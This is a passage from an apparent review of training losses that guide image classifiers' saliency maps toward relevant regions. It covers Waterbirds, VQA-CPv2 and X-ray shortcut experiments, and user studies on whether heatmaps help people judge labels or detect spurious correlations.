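A loss that targets EPG tends to raise EPG even if the network still relies on the same evidence. A better test is accuracy on images where a shortcut no longer works, which Rao and colleagues measured on Waterbirds-100. Its training images always show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while its test images also include the opposite pairings. They used bounding boxes for 1 percent of the training images and chose checkpoints using images where the shortcut still worked, so the opposite pairings remained a fair test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

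| Network | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos | Energy, input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos | L1, input | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | None | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary | Energy, input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary | Energy, last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary | L1, last layer | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 |

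The ordinary network improved most with guidance at its last layer, where its maps are nearly the same as Grad-CAM maps. The Energy loss raised overall accuracy by 7.3 points, but the guided network still relied heavily on the background. It correctly classified 99.5 percent of landbirds on land but only 56.1 percent of landbirds on water, where guessing would give 50 percent. Guidance at the input made the ordinary network worse on waterbirds on land.

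The group also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background and penalizing attribution to the bird. Applying the Energy loss at the input raised the B-cos network's overall accuracy from 80.1 to 83.6 percent but lowered the ordinary network's from 78.1 to 75.1 percent.

These experiments lack a control that guides the classifier toward the wrong place. If randomly placed boxes helped just as much, the gain wouldn't come from the boxes' location.

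### When irrelevant guidance works as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about an image. Such a network can often guess the answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training set are yellow, it can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset makes such guesses unreliable by giving the test questions a different distribution of answers from the training questions.

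Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by making the network's answers more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted relevance scores, which favored irrelevant regions, and with random scores. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
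| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The location of the guidance made no measurable difference. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the added loss helped by disrupting what the network had memorized about questions and answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 percent to 73.9 percent with HINT and 75.9 percent with SCR. To test this explanation, they replaced the guidance with a loss that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero and used no image regions. Applying this loss to 1 percent of the data gave an accuracy of 48.9 percent. On VQAv2, where the answer distribution doesn't change, HINT and SCR each lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

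Relevant guidance produced better explanations than other kinds of guidance. But when HINT answered correctly, the region that most affected its answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30 percent of the time.

In reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that faulty data hid the benefits of guidance. For many questions, the image features given to the network lacked the information needed for the answer. The usual way of finding relevant objects by position also marked too many. On the GQA dataset, it marked 5.4 objects per question, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. If half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, comparing relevant with irrelevant guidance will understate the difference between them. This could explain why relevant guidance had no advantage, but not why random guidance added eight points.

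It is unclear how far the result applies to backgrounds. A network can stop relying on the banana shortcut without changing how it uses the image, but the waterbird shortcut is in the image itself. Guiding a bird classifier toward the wrong region might well make it perform worse. Training with boxes swapped between images would be a simple way to test this.

### Better predictions without better maps

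Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that maps could improve without accuracy improving, and vice versa. They built two X-ray tasks with shortcuts. In one, 90 percent of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection of scans, while most of those in the test set came from another. In the other, the direction of the X-ray beam predicted pneumonia during training and its absence in the test set.

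They compared Ross and colleagues' penalty (RRR) with three other uses of masks. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalizes it outside the mask. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies. In the table, AUC is the chance that the network scores a sick patient higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. IoU is the overlap between the input-gradient map and the mask.

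| Training | Collection: AUC | Collection: IoU | Beam direction: AUC | Beam direction: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff made the best predictions, but its maps matched the mask slightly less well than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps matched the mask best, but its predictions were no better than guessing. The RRR penalty, which had solved the problem of the gray squares, hardly helped.

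Viviano and colleagues suggest that some shortcut features also occur inside the mask. If one hospital's scanner produces higher contrast, for example, the contrast is as visible in the lungs as in the shoulders, so shifting the heatmap to the lungs doesn't remove it. They also warn that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme. When there was no shortcut, guidance could do harm, as when ActDiff lowered the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63.

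### Recent tests with altered backgrounds

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect guidance to help. It splits an image into object and background and considers a network whose output has almost no gradient with respect to the background. If the object's relation to the label stays the same, changing the background should then have little effect. However, a loss on gradients constrains only how the network responds to small changes near the training images, not to large ones such as replacing a lake with a forest.

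Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this directly by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adding one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a color cast over the whole image. They tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on images in which the shortcut was random. Losses on input-gradient maps raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These figures are favorable because the researchers chose each loss's weight by its accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the class.

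The maps improved most clearly with gradient methods related to the one used in training, and less with occlusion, LIME and SHAP. CGC's gains on ImageNet likewise shrank under a saliency method that training hadn't used. In one experiment, where the corner square predicted the class 95 percent of the time, a combination of losses improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and the maps. But the maps scored worse on a test that perturbs pixels in order of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had shifted toward the clothing more than the network's reliance had. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it.

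No method worked reliably against the color cast, because it covers the clothing too.

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results for map losses. Its loss penalizes important regions outside the object's mask, using the LIMA search that Jiao and colleagues used for consistency. With a ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, the loss raised the share of Grad-CAM maps that hit the object from 37.9 to 48.9 percent, even though training hadn't used Grad-CAM. Accuracy rose from 41.2 to 55.9 percent.

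Chen and colleagues also included a control that most such studies lack. They trained two other sets of networks without any loss on maps, using the same masks only to blank out the background or replace it with one from another photograph. On the ResNet-101, these networks reached 56.3 and 55.9 percent, so the masks alone could account for the whole gain. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the map loss gave the best accuracy in three and changing the background did in the other three. They measured accuracy on photographs with their original backgrounds, so these results don't show which approach would do better when the background no longer predicts the class.

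### Boxes or consistency?

Consistency losses need less annotation than guidance, which requires someone to mark at least some images. CGC doesn't even need class labels. Guidance may come to need less manual work, since *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models trained on images and text are quickly removing the need for hand-drawn masks. However, automatic masks can mark the wrong object. The Energy loss tolerated boxes that were too large, but those boxes still contained the object, so this result doesn't show that it would tolerate a mask on the wrong one.

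A box loss also assumes that people know where the evidence should be, which is a stronger assumption than a consistency loss makes, namely that the evidence should move with the image. If overhead wires are the best way to tell a tram from a bus, a loss based on a box around the tram penalizes a legitimate clue. Both approaches assume that the map shows what the network used.

Training with bounding boxes can discourage a classifier from using a shortcut that moves with the image. When a horse picture is flipped, the watermark is still outside the horse's box, so the loss still penalizes the heat on it. On Waterbirds-100, this kind of penalty weakened a background shortcut but didn't remove it. Neither bounding-box training nor consistency training directly penalizes a cue inside the box, such as the faces and hair in the doctor-and-nurse pictures.

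When a watermark lies outside the horse, the outline used to train the map can instead be used to cut out the horse and place it on other backgrounds. Dembinsky and colleagues' results suggest trying this before adding a loss on the map. None of these studies tested both a consistency loss and a box loss on the same task where a shortcut stops working at test time, so we don't know how much of the waterbirds gain CGC could have achieved without boxes.

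## Do better-scoring maps help people judge a classifier?

Researchers usually evaluate a training loss with automatic scores, such as the share of a map's heat inside a bounding box. But people use maps to make decisions. A doctor may want to know whether a particular label is right, and a developer may want to know whether the network relies on a shortcut. In experiments with human users, maps have helped little with judging labels and somewhat more with finding shortcuts. A map's localization score has barely predicted whether the map would help someone judge a label.

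### Is this label right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested the first task on 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts. Each person saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence in that label, and then decided whether the label was right. One group of lay users had no other help. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

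- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture and has no access to the classifier
- the three training images with that label that were most similar to the photograph, judged by the classifier's own features

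About half of the lay users judged ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. The network had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Its "all" columns include the adversarial images, and the other columns cover only unaltered photographs.

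| Help in addition to the label | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, all | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 85.62 | 60.80 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 89.14 | 59.38 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 86.67 | 60.31 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
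| Score and salient-object map | 72.06 | 83.77 | 60.42 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Score and three similar images | 76.08 | 89.28 | 63.33 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object map, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either the similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. They also did about one point worse with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant.

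The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points from Grad-CAM, because each group had only 30 to 35 people and their scores on ImageNet typically varied by about 8 points from person to person. The task was also hard. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs.

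The columns for right and wrong labels suggest that Grad-CAM made people more willing to agree with the network. On both datasets, its users accepted more of the right labels and caught fewer of the wrong ones. The effect was stronger for Extremal Perturbation on the dog images, where its users caught only 32 percent of the wrong labels.

Agreeing with the network more often makes people more accurate when the network is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on the original mix of ImageNet photographs, most of which the network labels correctly and confidently. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.79 percent of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.79 percent of the time, and a heatmap raised this to as much as 88.77 percent. On the original mix of dog photographs, however, the automatic rule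 was more accurate than people with confidence scores or heatmaps, probably because few people knew the breeds.

The 11 experts also did better with similar images, scoring 76.67 percent compared with 68.00 percent with Grad-CAM. But this compares six people with five. No expert worked without an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped them.

### A map that ignores the classifier

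The salient-object map is a useful control because it contains no information about why the classifier chose a label. If people benefit from learning what the network used, they should do better with Grad-CAM. But the two groups' overall scores were within about a point of each other on both datasets.

The control also casts doubt on the gains for the original ImageNet mix. When the network was right and confident, people with only the confidence score accepted 92.23 percent of its labels, compared with 98.02 percent for Grad-CAM users. Users of the salient-object map accepted 95.69 percent, so more than half of the increase also appeared with a map that could not explain the decision. These figures come from only 50 photographs, so the exact share is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues also thought that some of the control's maps were poor and led users to reject more labels.

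They then checked whether people did better on photographs where the map matched the object's box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between the accuracy of people's decisions and the map's score was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU (the overlap with the box) and 0.15 for box accuracy. The highest of these accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy between photographs. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

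The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people saw each photograph with a given kind of map. This made the accuracy for a single photograph a very rough measurement, which weakens any correlation. The analysis also used only photographs that the network had labeled correctly, so it tests whether a well-placed map helps people accept a right label but not whether it helps them catch a wrong one.

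### Why a map on the object may not help

According to Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the network is right. In one of their examples, the network labels a bee eater "lorikeet", and the Grad-CAM map highlights the bird, as it presumably would if the bird were a lorikeet. The three similar images are more useful here because they show real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern the bee eater lacks.

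Some arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose a network is right 80 percent of the time, and its map falls on the object for 90 percent of the right labels and 85 percent of the wrong ones. When a user sees a map on the object, the probability that the label is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.85} \approx 0.81.$$

The map has raised the probability by only one point. If a new training method put every map on the object, localization would be perfect, but the probability would be exactly 0.8, the same as without a map. To help with this task, a loss would have to make the maps for right and wrong labels look more different, which CGC is not designed to do.

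In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that people had trouble using Grad-CAM maps to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The researchers recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies and hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. In one study, participants saw a bird photograph with the Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction. They judged 72.4 percent of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones.

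In another study, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and had to choose the right species. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Participants chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the network's own prediction was right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong. When the network was wrong, participants could still identify its predicted species 53.6 percent of the time. In those cases, the maps gave them some information about the network's choice but didn't help them find the right answer.

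Kim and colleagues also compared people's responses with scores from the pointing game, the energy pointing game and IoU. These scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in a prediction. In the ImageNet version of the four-map task, telling participants what the photograph showed slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the object may have preferred maps that covered it well, although good coverage was a poor guide to the right answer.

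### Can people find a shortcut?

A map that highlights a watermark can give a developer reason to suspect that the classifier uses a shortcut, even when every label is right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice such problems without knowing what to look for. They trained networks to rely on an added signal: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that the networks relied on it, they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes and checked that more than 85 percent were reassigned to the class associated with the signal.

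In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned half the participants about possible shortcuts. Some people saw SmoothGrad maps, and a control group saw only the network's predictions. The study did not test Grad-CAM.

Among people who were not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, a significant drop. People who were warned gave the same median ratings, but the drop was not significant. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad did not lead people to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names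 in advance.

Their measurements of the maps help explain the weak result. On dog photographs with the text tag, they compared each SmoothGrad map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The structural similarity was 0.76 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not, so a user who saw heat on the tag would have had little reason to suspect one network more than the other. Users who never looked at a tagged photograph had no direct way to discover the shortcut. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

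Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reads these data more favorably, because SmoothGrad made people less willing to recommend a faulty network. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps helped most consistently with detecting biases and bugs. In one of these studies, Grad-CAM helped people report that a network relied on an artifact in the data, while people who used Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. Professional developers also told interviewers that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about what a network was using. But some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem, and maps sometimes misled people about whether a network had relied on the picture or on a caption inside it.

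The two readings are compatible. Maps can raise suspicions about a classifier, and someone who already has a particular shortcut in mind can use maps of relevant images to look for it. Neither use shows that the network relies on the highlighted area.

### Evidence since 2024

Müller's review covers studies published up to early 2024, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 percent found no effect in at least one, and 30 percent found harm. Benefits were much rarer when people classified images than when they judged the AI. Teaching was an exception, as people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test without maps.

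The review found that map quality had surprisingly little effect. In one experiment, people estimated age from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, well-placed maps made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Müller also notes that automated scores usually diverge from the results of user studies, whether they measure faithfulness or agreement with regions that people have marked. Replacing the pointing game with a deletion test would therefore not guarantee more useful maps.

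A more recent positive result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two groups) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with one that did not. The explanations were detailed and specific to dermatology, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary heatmaps. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations raised doctors' confidence and their trust in the system. Higher trust is only useful if it leads doctors to agree with the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, and the experiments on ImageNet and dogs show that this doesn't always happen.

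*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of AI support. In visual reasoning, most of the improvement in people's accuracy came from seeing the AI's prediction, and the kinds of support added to it did not differ significantly. In logical reasoning with text, explanations written by a language model gave the best results. These results, like Müller's review, suggest that an explanation's value depends heavily on the task.

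### Maps from networks trained to improve them

None of these user studies showed people maps from a network trained with GCC, CGC or another consistency loss. The closest experiment is in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), which used networks trained to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. Their loss, from *CYBORG* (2021), is lower when the class activation maps match the regions that people marked as the ones they relied on for the same task.

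In the main experiment, 1,260 people each judged 18 faces without help and 18 with some form of AI support. Maps from the guided networks were closer to the regions that participants marked than maps from ordinary networks were. The mean squared difference was 0.13 for guided networks and 0.24 for ordinary ones, although structural similarity rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Participants were about 56 percent accurate with either kind of map, the same as with no help.

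Seeing the network's decision without a map did raise people's accuracy, to 59 percent overall and 61 percent with the guided networks. Boyd and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the guided networks' better predictions. When people saw the map as well as the decision, they agreed with the network more often but were less accurate. The networks were right only about 50 to 60 percent of the time, so even a perfect explanation might not have helped much. A more accurate network would have allowed a fairer test of the maps.

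The experiment also shows that a user study of CGC would have to control for the networks' predictions, which could themselves explain why people did better with a CGC network. The study should therefore use photographs to which the CGC network and the one it is compared with give the same label. Half of those labels could be wrong, to test whether people catch mistakes. A second test could use networks with a known shortcut, such as the logo in the horse pictures. If CGC moved the heat from the logo to the horse while the network still relied on the logo, people would probably find the shortcut less often, even though the map's localization score had improved.
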